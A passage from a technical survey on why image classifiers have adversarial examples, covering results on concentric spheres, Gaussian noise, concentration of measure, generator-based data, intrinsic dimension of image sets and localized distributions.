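The network assigns a point to the outer sphere if its score is above 1, so the decision boundary is an ellipsoid. A point on the inner sphere that lies on the i-th axis has the score α_i, which must not exceed 1, and the matching point on the outer sphere has the score 1.69α_i, which must not be below 1. The network makes no errors if and only if every coefficient α_i lies between 0.592 and 1.

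The network was trained on a fixed set of a million points and made no errors on 20 million test points, yet most of its coefficients were outside this range. The paper gives two sets of numbers, one with 325 of the 500 coefficients wrong and an estimated error rate of 10^−20, the other with 394 wrong and a rate of 10^−11. A figure caption that uses the second rate refers to 100,000 training points, so the two sets may describe different networks. Both rates come from extending a bell curve very far into its tail, and Gilmer and colleagues were unsure how accurate that is.

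The errors can cancel even when every coefficient is wrong. Suppose half of the 500 coefficients are 0.4 and the other half are 1.2. For a random point on the inner sphere, each squared coordinate averages 1/500, so the score is close to the average coefficient, 0.8. Its standard deviation is 0.025, which puts the threshold of 1 eight standard deviations away. On the outer sphere, the score averages 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.043, again about eight standard deviations from the threshold. The classifier errs on fewer than one random point in a trillion.

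An attacker can undo the cancellation by shifting some of the point's length from the coordinates with coefficient 0.4 to those with 1.2. The score of an inner point reaches 1 when the second group holds three quarters of the squared length instead of half. This requires rotating the point by 15 degrees, which moves it by only 0.26.

The same averaging lets a network ignore much of its input. Gilmer and colleagues trained a quadratic network with 1,000 hidden units on spheres with d = 2,000. The network can respond to at most 1,000 directions, half the number needed for a perfect solution, but its estimated error rates were 10^−21 on the inner sphere and 10^−9 on the outer. If an attacker moves a point on the outer sphere toward the directions the network ignores, the point's score falls and the network classifies it as inner.

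Ordinary training does not remove such errors because it minimizes the average loss, which points this rare barely affect. In one test, Gilmer and colleagues started the network with all coefficients correct, then trained it on a fixed set of points. The average loss on new points fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples.

### What happens with unlimited data

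With an unlimited supply of new points, the quadratic network at d = 500 reached the perfect solution. All its coefficients were in the allowed range, and it had no adversarial examples. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires any errors to be close to most points but does not require errors to exist. When the error rate is zero, the theorem sets no limit on the distance to the nearest error.

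In high dimensions, a small amount of error is therefore enough to put almost every point in the spheres task at risk, but dimension alone does not make the task fragile, because the errors come from training and the design of the network. The ReLU network was also trained on 50 million fresh points and still made errors. The quadratic network had an advantage because its boundary is an ellipsoid, which can be a sphere, the boundary that the task needs. Gilmer and colleagues suggested that a large enough network trained on an extremely large set of images might also make no errors, but their experiment did not test this.

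Other methods can solve the task with less data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier built on the distances between data points, and argues that it makes almost no errors with a modest number of points, even under attack. It works because distances concentrate, the same property that makes nearest neighbours hard to tell apart. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere 1.84, and two on different spheres 1.64, so distances to a few known points show which sphere a new point is on.

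### Whether images behave like the spheres

Gilmer and colleagues did not claim that images obey the same limit, and their test on MNIST shows that images need not. They looked for a set that contains 1% of the digit images and lies as far as possible from the rest. Because a flat cut gives the best set on a sphere, they cut the space of images perpendicular to the direction in which MNIST varies most. The average L2 distance from an image to this set was 6.59. The average distance to the nearest error was 1.3 for an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, and about 5.0 for an adversarially trained network with an error rate of 1.4%.

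Points on the sphere vary equally in every direction, so all flat cuts with the same error rate are equally far from the points on average. Digit images vary mostly in about 100 of their 784 directions. A cut across one of those 100 directions is far from most images, while a cut across a direction with little variation passes close to all of them. The ordinary network's errors were about five times closer than its error rate required, so the shape of the data cannot be the main reason for the network's fragility here.

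The average distance to an error can be large even when a minority of images are very close to one. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) instead estimated the smallest share of images that could lie within a given distance of an error, for any classifier with a given error rate. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that this minimum was in most settings far below the share of images that were actually vulnerable, even for the best robust networks of the time.

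In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) again used flat cuts to improve the estimate. For CIFAR-10 and changes of L-infinity size 8/255, the estimated share of images that could in principle be safe rose from about 82% to above 93%. They concluded that concentration of measure is not the main cause of fragility, at least on these sets of images.

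Both estimates show only that a remote error set exists, not that any training method could produce a classifier with those errors. A flat cut through the images is also unrelated to what the images depict. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a realistic limit must take the labels into account. The evidence does rule out the simple argument that images must behave like points on a sphere because they have many pixels. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also judges that the sphere result alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. The next section discusses theorems for other distributions, which likewise apply to images only if images meet their assumptions.

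### Errors in Gaussian noise

Even for photographs, the noisy copies of a single picture follow a high-dimensional distribution that we know exactly. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every coordinate. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked how close errors should be to a picture, given how often a classifier fails on noisy copies of that picture.

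Suppose the boundary near the picture is flat. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and this part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in any dimension. If a share μ of the noisy copies is misclassified, the boundary must be at the distance

σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

With σ = 1/√d, the noise has a typical length of 1 and the formula is the one for the sphere.

For example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the boundary at a distance of 0.23. In three dimensions the noise has a length of about 0.17, so an error at that distance isn't surprisingly close. At d = 3,072 the noise has a length of 5.54, and the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. This is the √d gap between random and worst-case directions from the previous section, expressed in terms of a measurable error rate.

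Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network failed 1% of the time, then used gradient search to look for the nearest error. Most pictures lay close to the predicted line, whether the network was trained normally or with noise. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

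The agreement is approximate for single pictures. In one CIFAR-10 example with σ = 0.04, the network misclassified 0.21% of noisy copies as frogs. The formula gives a distance of 0.115, and the search found an error at 0.159. (The paper gives the prediction as 0.081, which would fit an error rate of about 2.1%.) For a photograph of a panda with σ = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as miniature poodles. That rate predicts a distance of 0.246, and the search found an error at 0.189. When the search allowed any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri. If the boundary were flat, one that close would cause 38% of the noisy copies to be classified as indris, so the boundary there is probably curved.

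### A theorem about noisy pictures

If a classifier fails on a share μ of the noisy copies, and μ is less than half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), whatever the shape of the boundary. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which implies that, for a given μ, the error set lies farthest from typical noisy copies when its boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues measured the median distance for five networks and found that all were close to the limit.

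The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, and the clean picture can be much farther from an error. For example, a classifier could be right everywhere within a distance of 5.7 from a CIFAR-10 picture and wrong everywhere beyond. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would land outside this ball. A typical noisy copy would be 5.54 from the picture and so only about 0.16 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23, while the clean picture would be 5.7 from any error. The theorem allows this, but measurements show that real networks do not behave this way.

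An exception also occurs in practice. A network adversarially trained on MNIST resisted small changes better than an ordinary network but was less accurate in noise, scoring 78.2% at σ = 0.3 compared with the ordinary network's 96.9%. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes and makes its response to the input far from linear.

With that exception, the link makes noise an easy way to test a defence. Several published defences had only made the gradient useless for finding errors, without moving the errors farther away. Ford and colleagues tested some of these, and none improved accuracy on noisy inputs.

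If the nearest error is about as far away as the error rate in noise predicts, we don't need a strange boundary to explain it. We still need to explain why networks fail on noisy pictures that people find easy. Training on such pictures does not fully solve the problem. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

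### Later tests with noise

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how poorly random noise reveals nearby errors. They trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found adversarial examples for about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes to each of these images, with each change no longer than a fixed multiple of the successful attack's length.

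| Greatest length of the noise, relative to the attack | Images with at least one error in 2,000 tries |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% |
| 5 times | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 40.57% |

The last figure is much higher than a flat boundary would give. At d = 3,072, noise ten times as long as the distance to a flat boundary crosses it only about once in 60 million tries. The two results conflict only mildly, though, because a small change in distance greatly changes the probability in the tail of a bell curve. A flat boundary at about 0.6 times the length of the attack would give one error in 2,000 tries. So either the search missed shorter attacks, or the boundary curves around the image and leaves more room for errors than a flat one.

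Researchers disagree about whether training with noise makes networks robust. Ford and colleagues saw a moderate improvement. Sutton and colleagues found that training with even strong noise hardly reduced the share of images open to attack and considerably lowered accuracy.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, obtained a much larger benefit on artificial images. They objected that the spheres have no equivalent of a change too small to notice, because the points do not depict anything. Their own task was to tell whether a curve drawn in a 60-by-60-pixel image crosses itself. A program generates the curves and computes the right answer, so data were practically unlimited, and they trained on 66 million different images.

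The network reached 98.75% accuracy on new images, but attacks of L2 length 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced this to 12.86%. Adding Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08 during training raised accuracy under the same attack to 92.84%. When the attacker could change only the shape of the curve, so that every altered image still showed a curve, the accuracy of the network trained without noise never fell below 94.8%. Most of the errors in this task were therefore off the data manifold, unlike those on the spheres, and the rest were mostly curves that people also find hard to judge.

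The flat-boundary formula may explain why noise helped so much more here. At σ = 0.08, an image is more than 0.15 from the boundary if the network fails on fewer than 3% of its noisy copies. With 66 million clean training images, a network can plausibly learn to keep its failure rate below 3% for most images. CIFAR-10 has far fewer images, and the network that Ford and colleagues trained with stronger noise still failed on 22.5% of noisy test images.

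More pixels made the defence harder. Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the images, to 120 by 120 pixels, and doubled the L2 length of the attack to 0.30, which keeps the change per pixel the same. The noise-trained network's accuracy under attack fell from 92.84% to 88.52%, although an ordinarily trained network's accuracy on unaltered images rose to 99.59%. They expected the defence to need more and more data as images grow, because the volume around the data manifold that a network must learn to classify increases exponentially.

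## Theorems for any classifier: the unit cube and other concentrated distributions

The result for concentric spheres concerns one distribution, points spread evenly over a sphere. In 2018, several groups proved that adversarial examples must exist under much broader assumptions about the data, no matter how the classifier is designed or trained. How much these theorems explain depends on whether photographs meet the assumptions and on what counts as an adversarial example.

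### The concentration function

If a set A contains at least half of a distribution's probability, we can expand it by adding every point within distance ε of it. The concentration function α(ε) is the largest share of the probability that can lie outside the expanded set, over all such A. Concentration of measure means that α(ε) is tiny even for small ε.

For points spread evenly in the unit cube, with distance measured in the L2 norm,

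α(ε) ≤ exp(−πε²).

This bound is 4.3% at ε = 1 and about 3.5 in a million at ε = 2. It does not depend on d, although the typical distance between two random points grows as √d and is 22.6 at d = 3,072.

The proof starts with a Gaussian cloud, in which each coordinate z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is then uniform between 0 and 1, so applying Φ to every coordinate turns the cloud into an evenly filled cube. The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so two points end up at most about 0.4 times as far apart as they were. Among sets that contain half the Gaussian cloud, one bounded by a flat cut again leaves the largest share of points more than t away, and that share is 1 − Φ(t). In the cube, the share of points more than ε away from any set that fills half of it is therefore at most 1 − Φ(2.51ε), which is slightly below exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

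### The theorem for the unit cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, used this fact to prove a limit on the robustness of any classifier of images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. They consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube's volume, which is true of nearly all classes when there are more than two.

The rest of the cube then has a volume of at least 1/2, and expanding it by ε covers all but a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). The points left uncovered are safe, because the classifier assigns them to the class and no change of L2 length ε or less alters that.

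A small volume could still contain many of the class's images if the images crowd together there. Let U be the peak density of the class, where a density of 1 means that the images are spread evenly over the whole cube. The safe points contain at most U times their volume in probability. A random image of the class is therefore either misclassified already or within ε of a misclassified point, with probability at least

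1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%. When d = 3,072, a change of L2 length 1 spread evenly over the coordinates alters each by 0.018, or between four and five brightness steps. In a 224 by 224 colour image, the same change alters each coordinate by about two thirds of a step.

The 2018 paper states the theorem with −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected this to −πε², the exponent the original proof gives. The printed version is false for some classifiers. For example, if a classifier compares an image's average brightness with 1/2 and d is large, about 10 in 100 million random points are safe at ε = 1.5, but the printed upper bound is fewer than 8.

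U = 1 is an extreme case, because no classifier could tell the classes apart if each were spread evenly over the whole cube. If ten classes each fill their own tenth of the cube, U is 10 and the formula gives 93% at ε = 1. A sharper version, which uses the fact that each region is smaller than half the cube, gives 99.9%. So classes can be perfectly separable and still have almost all their points close to a boundary.

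The result is much weaker when changes are measured by L-infinity size. A change of L2 length 1 has an L-infinity size of at most 1, but a change of L-infinity size 1 can turn any image into any other. No theorem that covers all classifiers can be much stronger, because a classifier may use only one coordinate and switch class when it passes 1/2. An attacker then has to change that coordinate by 0.25 on average, whatever the dimension.

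Shafahi and colleagues also considered attacks that change only a few coordinates, but by any amount. With U = 1, changing 128 of 3,072 coordinates is enough to mislead any classifier on at least 99% of a class.

### Everything depends on the peak density

Suppose a class is uniformly distributed over a smaller cube with side s. Its density is then U = s^(−d) inside that cube, which is very large in high dimensions even if s is only slightly below 1. The next table shows how long a change must be for the theorem to guarantee that it works for 99% of the class at d = 3,072.

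| Side of the smaller cube | U | L2 length needed for 99% | Typical distance between two images of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 22.6 |
| 0.99 | 3 × 10^13 | 3.2 | 22.4 |
| 0.9 | 4 × 10^140 | 10.2 | 20.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 × 10^924 | 26.0 | 11.3 |

In the last row, the guaranteed change is more than twice as long as the distance between two images of the class, so the theorem is no longer useful in practice. But a large U does not make the images safe. If all the classes share the same small cube, we can rescale it to side 1 and apply the theorem again, and the change needed is half as long as it was for the full cube. Whether a robust classifier can exist depends on both how far apart the classes are and how densely each is packed.

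Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that U is infinite if images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, which has no volume. They suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, so that the data fill some volume, and then looking for adversarial examples of the noisy images. This makes U finite but still very large. If the noise is uniform within ±0.05, the noisy copies of a single image have a density of 10^3,072, for which the theorem requires a change of length 47, while the diagonal of the whole cube is only 55. A class contains many images, which lowers U, but not nearly enough to make the required change small unless the class's intrinsic dimension is close to d.

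A weaker result holds even for classes whose distributions are much less spread out. If a class occupies at least about 2 × 10^−137 of the cube, at least one of its images has an adversarial example within ε = 10. That image may be very unusual, so the result does not explain why attacks succeed on almost every photograph.

The theorem covers every way of assigning pictures to classes, including a person's judgements. Suppose people would still recognize 99% of the images in a class after any change of L2 length 5, which is about 0.09 per coordinate if spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates. The formula then implies that the peak density U for this class is at least 4 × 10^35. With such a large U, the theorem gives almost no guarantee that changes of that length can fool a network either. It therefore cannot explain why networks fail on changes that people easily withstand.

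A classifier might also label most of the cube "don't know" and leave very little volume for the actual classes. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could still make such a classifier useless by pushing images into the "don't know" region.

### Digits enlarged by copying pixels

To study the effect of dimension separately, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. They proved that this does not change the best achievable robustness relative to image size. Every classifier for the original digits fails on a certain share under changes of L2 length ε if and only if every classifier for the enlarged digits fails on the same share under changes of length bε, which are equally large per pixel. The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other by copying pixels or averaging blocks.

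Networks with ordinary training did not reach this limit. They were far more vulnerable on enlarged digits than on the originals, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found with enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. With adversarial training, the length of the change a network could withstand doubled each time the image width doubled, up to 112 by 112 pixels.

They then compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 coordinates, with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attributed at least part of this to CIFAR-10's lower peak density, since its neighbouring pixels are less correlated and its pictures are more varied. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension.

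The experiment settles little about the theorem. When the pixels in each block are identical, the enlarged digits have no volume and U is infinite, so it does not test what happens when d grows and U stays moderate. The comparison with CIFAR-10 does not isolate the effect of U either, because photographs of animals and vehicles are also harder to classify than digits, and nobody measured U for either set. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues called the findings inconclusive, mainly because the setting is so simple, and turned to real photographs at several resolutions.

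### Images generated from Gaussian noise

A different assumption allows the data to have a low intrinsic dimension. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) suppose that a generator produces every image from k random numbers, called latent variables, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Many image generators of the time worked this way. The generator must be smooth, meaning that moving the latent variables by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t, where L is a constant.

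Any classifier of the images also divides the space of latent variables into regions, one for each class. If no class has more than half of the probability, the rule for Gaussian clouds implies that most points lie close to another region. A short step in the latent variables produces only a small change in the image, so the share of images whose class can be altered by a change of length η is at least

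1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L this is 83%. If we scale the images so that their average length equals that of the latent variables, about √k, an image is typically √k/(2L) times as long as the change. With L = 1, the change is 20% of the image's length for k = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000. The relevant dimension is the number of latent variables, not the number of pixels.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that the same change can often fool two classifiers. If the two disagree on 2% of images, at least 79% of images have a single change of length 2L that alters both answers. This could explain why attacks transfer between networks, but only for changes of the length the theorem requires.

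They computed the limit for two image sets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), using a trained generator with k = 100. The table gives the L2 length, as a share of the average image's length, within which at least a quarter of images can be misclassified. One column restricts the attacker to images the generator can produce, and the other allows any change.

| Images | Network | Limit for any classifier | Measured, generated images only | Measured, any change |
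|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | LeNet, two layers | 0.36 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| SVHN | ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 0.10 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network can be fooled by a change about 500 times shorter than the limit, and an adversarially trained one by a change 50 times shorter. The limit may be too high, because L measures the generator's worst-case stretching of distances. In the latent space, where the limit does not depend on L, the networks came within a factor of about 2.4 to 6.4 of it.

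Some of the fragility is avoidable in principle. Suppose a classifier first replaces its input with the nearest image that the generator can produce, and then classifies that image. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the shortest successful change of any kind is then at least half as long as the shortest one within the generated images. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, it was only a twentieth to a thirtieth as long, so much of their vulnerability comes from how they respond to inputs that the generator would never produce.

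With a smooth generator, as the latent variables move gradually from those for a cat to those for a truck, the image must also change gradually, and somewhere in between it shows neither clearly. It is doubtful that natural images behave this way. A person's answers would also have to change along such paths. Fawzi and colleagues therefore argued that if small changes do not fool people, no smooth generator with very many latent variables can describe natural images. At k = 100, their limits are large enough to be consistent with small changes not fooling people. They suggested that a separate generator for each class, which would remove the paths between classes, might be more realistic.

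*Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) describes a later test on generated images for which the best possible classifier was known. On one sample image per setting, the attack succeeded at an L2 length of 22.6 with one latent variable, 11 with ten and 7 with a hundred. Single images are weak evidence, but in a larger test, the additional errors from attacks of length 12 fell to zero as the number of pixels grew relative to the number of latent variables. Both results support the idea that a low intrinsic dimension can protect a good classifier even when the ambient dimension is high.

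### Any classifier that makes some errors

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that if inputs come from a concentrated distribution and a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b) for some distance b, then more than half of all inputs lie within b of an error. The theorem holds for classes of any shape.

To see why, suppose that a set with at least half of the probability lay farther than b from every error. Expanding this set by b would cover all but α(b) of the probability. The errors have more probability than α(b), so the expanded set would contain some of them. A point of the original set would then be within b of an error, which contradicts the assumption. So at least half of the inputs lie within b of an error, and a second expansion, starting from these inputs, reaches almost all the others.

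If a classifier on the unit cube has an error rate of 1%, half of the inputs are within an L2 distance of about 1.2 of an error, and 99% are within 2.4. Reducing the error rate to 1 in a million raises these distances only to 2.1 and 3.3. For half of the inputs to be farther from an error than a tenth of the typical distance between two points, the error rate has to be below about 1 in 10 million at d = 3,072 and below 10^−342 at d = 150,528.

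The argument works for any distribution with a small concentration function. Mahloujifar and colleagues give spheres, balls, Gaussian clouds and random permutations as examples. The argument also works for every distribution with independent coordinates, if distance means the number of coordinates changed. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, did the calculation for random strings of d bits. Flipping about 1.17√d bits raises an error rate of 1% to 50%, and flipping 2.34√d bits raises it to 99%. For 10,000 bits, that means 117 and 234 flips.

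A nearby error might still be too hard for an attacker to find. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find one in time polynomial in d when the coordinates are independent. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether images are concentrated enough for the argument to matter. Later estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 suggest that these images are not concentrated enough.

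### Three definitions of an adversarial example

The theorems do not all prove the same thing, because they differ in which answer they compare with the classifier's answer for the changed input. Diochnos and colleagues distinguished three definitions.

| Definition | The answer for the changed input must differ from | Can a perfect classifier have adversarial examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | the classifier's answer for the original | yes |
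| Error region | the right answer for the changed input | no |
| Corrupted instance | the right answer for the original | yes |

A perfect classifier gives the right answer for every input, including changed ones, so it has no error region. The other two definitions still count a changed input as an adversarial example if the change alters the right answer.

Suppose the task is to decide whether an image's average brightness is above 1/2, and the images are random points in the cube. A perfect classifier computes the average. A typical point is about 0.2 from the boundary in L2 distance, which at d = 3,072 is less than one brightness step when spread evenly across the coordinates. An attacker can therefore change the answer with an invisible change to the image. The changed image is an adversarial example by the first and third definitions, but the new answer is correct because the average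 has crossed 1/2.

Fawzi and colleagues use prediction change, so their theorem also applies to perfect classifiers but does not show that any answer is wrong. Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem and the result for spheres use the error region, so they guarantee real mistakes, but only for classifiers that already make some. Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the new answer with the class the original image came from, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe Shafahi and colleagues' definition as prediction change.

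For photographs, the three definitions usually agree. They give the same result if the classifier is right about the original and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. But a theorem that guarantees a change of a certain length does not guarantee that the picture still shows the same thing. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition in general because it does not need that assumption. They found that the definitions can give significantly different results even for simple rules that check whether certain bits are all 1.

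### Attacks that aim at a chosen class

An attacker may want a particular wrong answer, such as "pineapple", rather than any wrong answer. The region for that class may fill much less than half of the cube, so the original argument does not apply directly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended it by assuming that every class region fills a volume of at least V₀, which must not shrink as d grows.

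Their proof expands the chosen region in two stages. An expansion by

ε₀ = √(ln(1/V₀)/π)

is enough to reach half of the cube, and a further expansion by ε covers all but exp(−πε²) of it. As before, multiplying this remainder by U limits the share of a class's images that are out of reach. The chosen target therefore adds at most ε₀ to the length of the change, which is 0.86 if every region fills at least a tenth of the cube and 1.5 if every region fills at least a thousandth.

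This extra length does not depend on d, so it matters less as d grows if the mean squared error per coordinate stays fixed. For a mean squared error of 0.001, the L2 length is 1.75 at d = 3,072, and adding 0.86 more than doubles the error. At d = 150,528, the length is 12.3, and adding 0.86 raises the error by only 14%.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier result for chosen classes. However, an appendix to the 2018 paper by Mahloujifar and colleagues uses the same two-stage expansion to prove a theorem for any concentrated distribution. The 2026 paper adds the calculation for the cube and the comparison with attacks that succeed if the classifier gives any wrong answer.

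The extension requires the same condition on U as the original theorem, and it also assumes a lower limit on volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for an accurate classifier, because m regions have an average volume of 1/m. But one region can still be tiny with that average, even if the classifier is accurate on photographs. Photographs occupy so little of the cube that a network can classify them all correctly and divide the rest very unevenly.

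## Real images fill a tiny part of the input space: when robust classifiers exist

The theorems about the cube limit robustness only if the images of a class spread through a large part of it, and photographs fill a tiny part. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^7,398 possible images, and nearly all of them look like static. Even if 10^100 of them were recognizable, that would be only about one in 10^7,298.

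Moving an object slightly or dimming the light in a recognizable image gives another recognizable image, while changing pixels at random gives static. If there are only a few ways to turn one photograph into another, photographs lie on or near a surface of low intrinsic dimension.

### Estimating intrinsic dimension from neighbour distances

When points spread evenly over a surface of intrinsic dimension m, the number of points within a distance r of any one grows as r^m, regardless of the ambient dimension. Doubling the distance gives four times as many neighbours on a two-dimensional surface and about a thousand times as many on a ten-dimensional one.

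Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used this growth to estimate m for standard image sets. For each image they measured the L2 distances T₁, …, T_k to its k nearest neighbours and averaged ln(T_k/T_j) over all j below k. The expected value of this average is 1/m, so they took the mean over all images and inverted it. The method works because the distances become more alike as m grows. The average is 0.5 for m = 2 but 0.038 for m = 26, meaning that the nearer neighbours are typically only about 4% closer than the k-th.

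| Image set | Ambient dimension d | Estimate with k = 3 | Estimate with k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

To check the method, Pope and colleagues applied it to pictures from an image generator. When they let only 10 of its 128 latent variables vary, the estimates settled around 10.

The values for real images are less certain. The formula assumes that the points are independent and evenly spread within each neighbourhood. If that were exactly true, the estimates would hardly depend on k, but they roughly double between k = 3 and k = 20. Pope and colleagues also rejected several other estimators, partly because the results looked unreasonable for some images. Researchers are still developing such methods, for example in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*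 (2026).

The estimates also apply only at the scale of the distances between neighbouring photographs, which are usually much larger than an adversarial change. At a finer scale, camera noise varies in every pixel, so 26 numbers cannot determine a CIFAR-10 picture exactly. Still, even ten times the estimated dimension would be far below d.

Intrinsic dimension also seems to determine how much data a network needs. Pope and colleagues trained networks to distinguish two dog breeds in generated pictures. The networks needed more pictures as the number of latent variables rose from 16 to 128, but enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels per side made little difference. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues likewise found that enlarging pictures left accuracy unchanged, but it made networks more vulnerable. Extra coordinates that carry no information therefore seem to harm robustness more than accuracy.

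### Localized distributions

The theorems in the previous section derive a limit on robustness from properties of the data. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) instead ask what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. They scale all inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1 and measure changes by L2 length.

A distribution is localized, with constants C, ε and δ, if some set S contains at least 1 − δ of the probability and has a volume of at most

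C · e^(−εd).

Pal and colleagues call such a distribution "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure, a very different property. For example, points spread evenly through a high-dimensional ball have strong concentration of measure but are not localized relative to that ball.

A classifier's robust error is the share of inputs that it gets wrong, either as they are or after some change of length ε or less. Pal and colleagues proved that if a classifier has a robust error of at most δ, at least one class is localized, with C equal to the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

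For the proof, call this region A. The safe points are those whose surrounding ball of radius ε lies entirely inside A. Since the robust error is at most δ, at least one class has 1 − δ of its probability on safe points. Adding a ball of radius ε around every safe point gives a set that still fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, when we add two sets in this way, the d-th root of the volume of the result is at least the sum of the d-th roots of their volumes. The d-th root of the ball's volume is ε times that of the unit ball, which is at least ε times that of A. So the d-th root of the safe volume is at most 1 − ε times that of A, and

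safe volume ≤ (1 − ε)^d · volume of A ≤ e^(−εd) · volume of A.

With ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, the safe points fill at most 3 × 10^−141 of the region.

This requirement is easy to meet in high dimensions. The proof assumes that the data stay at least 0.1 away from the edge of the unit ball and that ε is at most 0.1. Such data lie in a ball of radius 0.9, which has 0.9^d of the unit ball's volume, so they are localized relative to the whole ball whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem improves on this only by comparing the safe volume with A instead of the whole ball.

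For example, suppose the points fill the smaller ball evenly and a flat cut through the centre divides them into two classes. At d = 3,072, almost every point is within 0.1 of the other class, so no accurate classifier can be robust. Pal and colleagues infer from the robustness of human vision that natural images are localized. That is very likely true, but localization does not guarantee that an accurate classifier can be robust.

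### Localized classes that are far apart

Localization does not determine where the classes lie relative to one another, so several classes may share the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a second condition. Each class must have a set that contains at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Under this condition, some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ.

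The proof constructs this classifier by assigning to each class every point within ε of that class's set, except points that are also within ε of another class's set. If an input lies in its own class's set and more than 2ε from all the others, a change of length ε or less leaves it within ε of its own set and more than ε from the rest, so its classification stays the same. Inputs without this guarantee have total probability at most δ + γ.

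The argument never uses the volumes of the sets, so separation does all the work.

In one of their examples, separation between the classes makes dimension irrelevant. Every coordinate runs from −1 to 1. In class 1 the first coordinate is almost zero, in class 2 the second coordinate is almost zero, and the others vary freely. The classes come close together only where both the first and second coordinates are near zero. For changes of length ε, the robust error is at most about 2ε, or 10% when ε is 0.05, whether the dimension d is 10 or a million.

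In another example, only one class is dense. Class 1 lies in a cap within 0.1 radians of a pole of the sphere, packed so tightly around the pole that its peak density is infinite. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. If a classifier's boundary follows the edge of the cap, steps of 0.02 can carry 20% of class 1 across it, but almost none of class 2, because nearly all of class 2 lies near the equator. This is consistent with the earlier theorems, because their limits rule nothing out when the peak density is infinite.

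### A classifier built from subspaces

Pal and colleagues then built a classifier for data in which each class lies near its own linear subspace, a flat surface through the origin. The classifier represents a new image as a weighted sum of stored training images plus a small remainder. It penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values so that it uses only a few training images.

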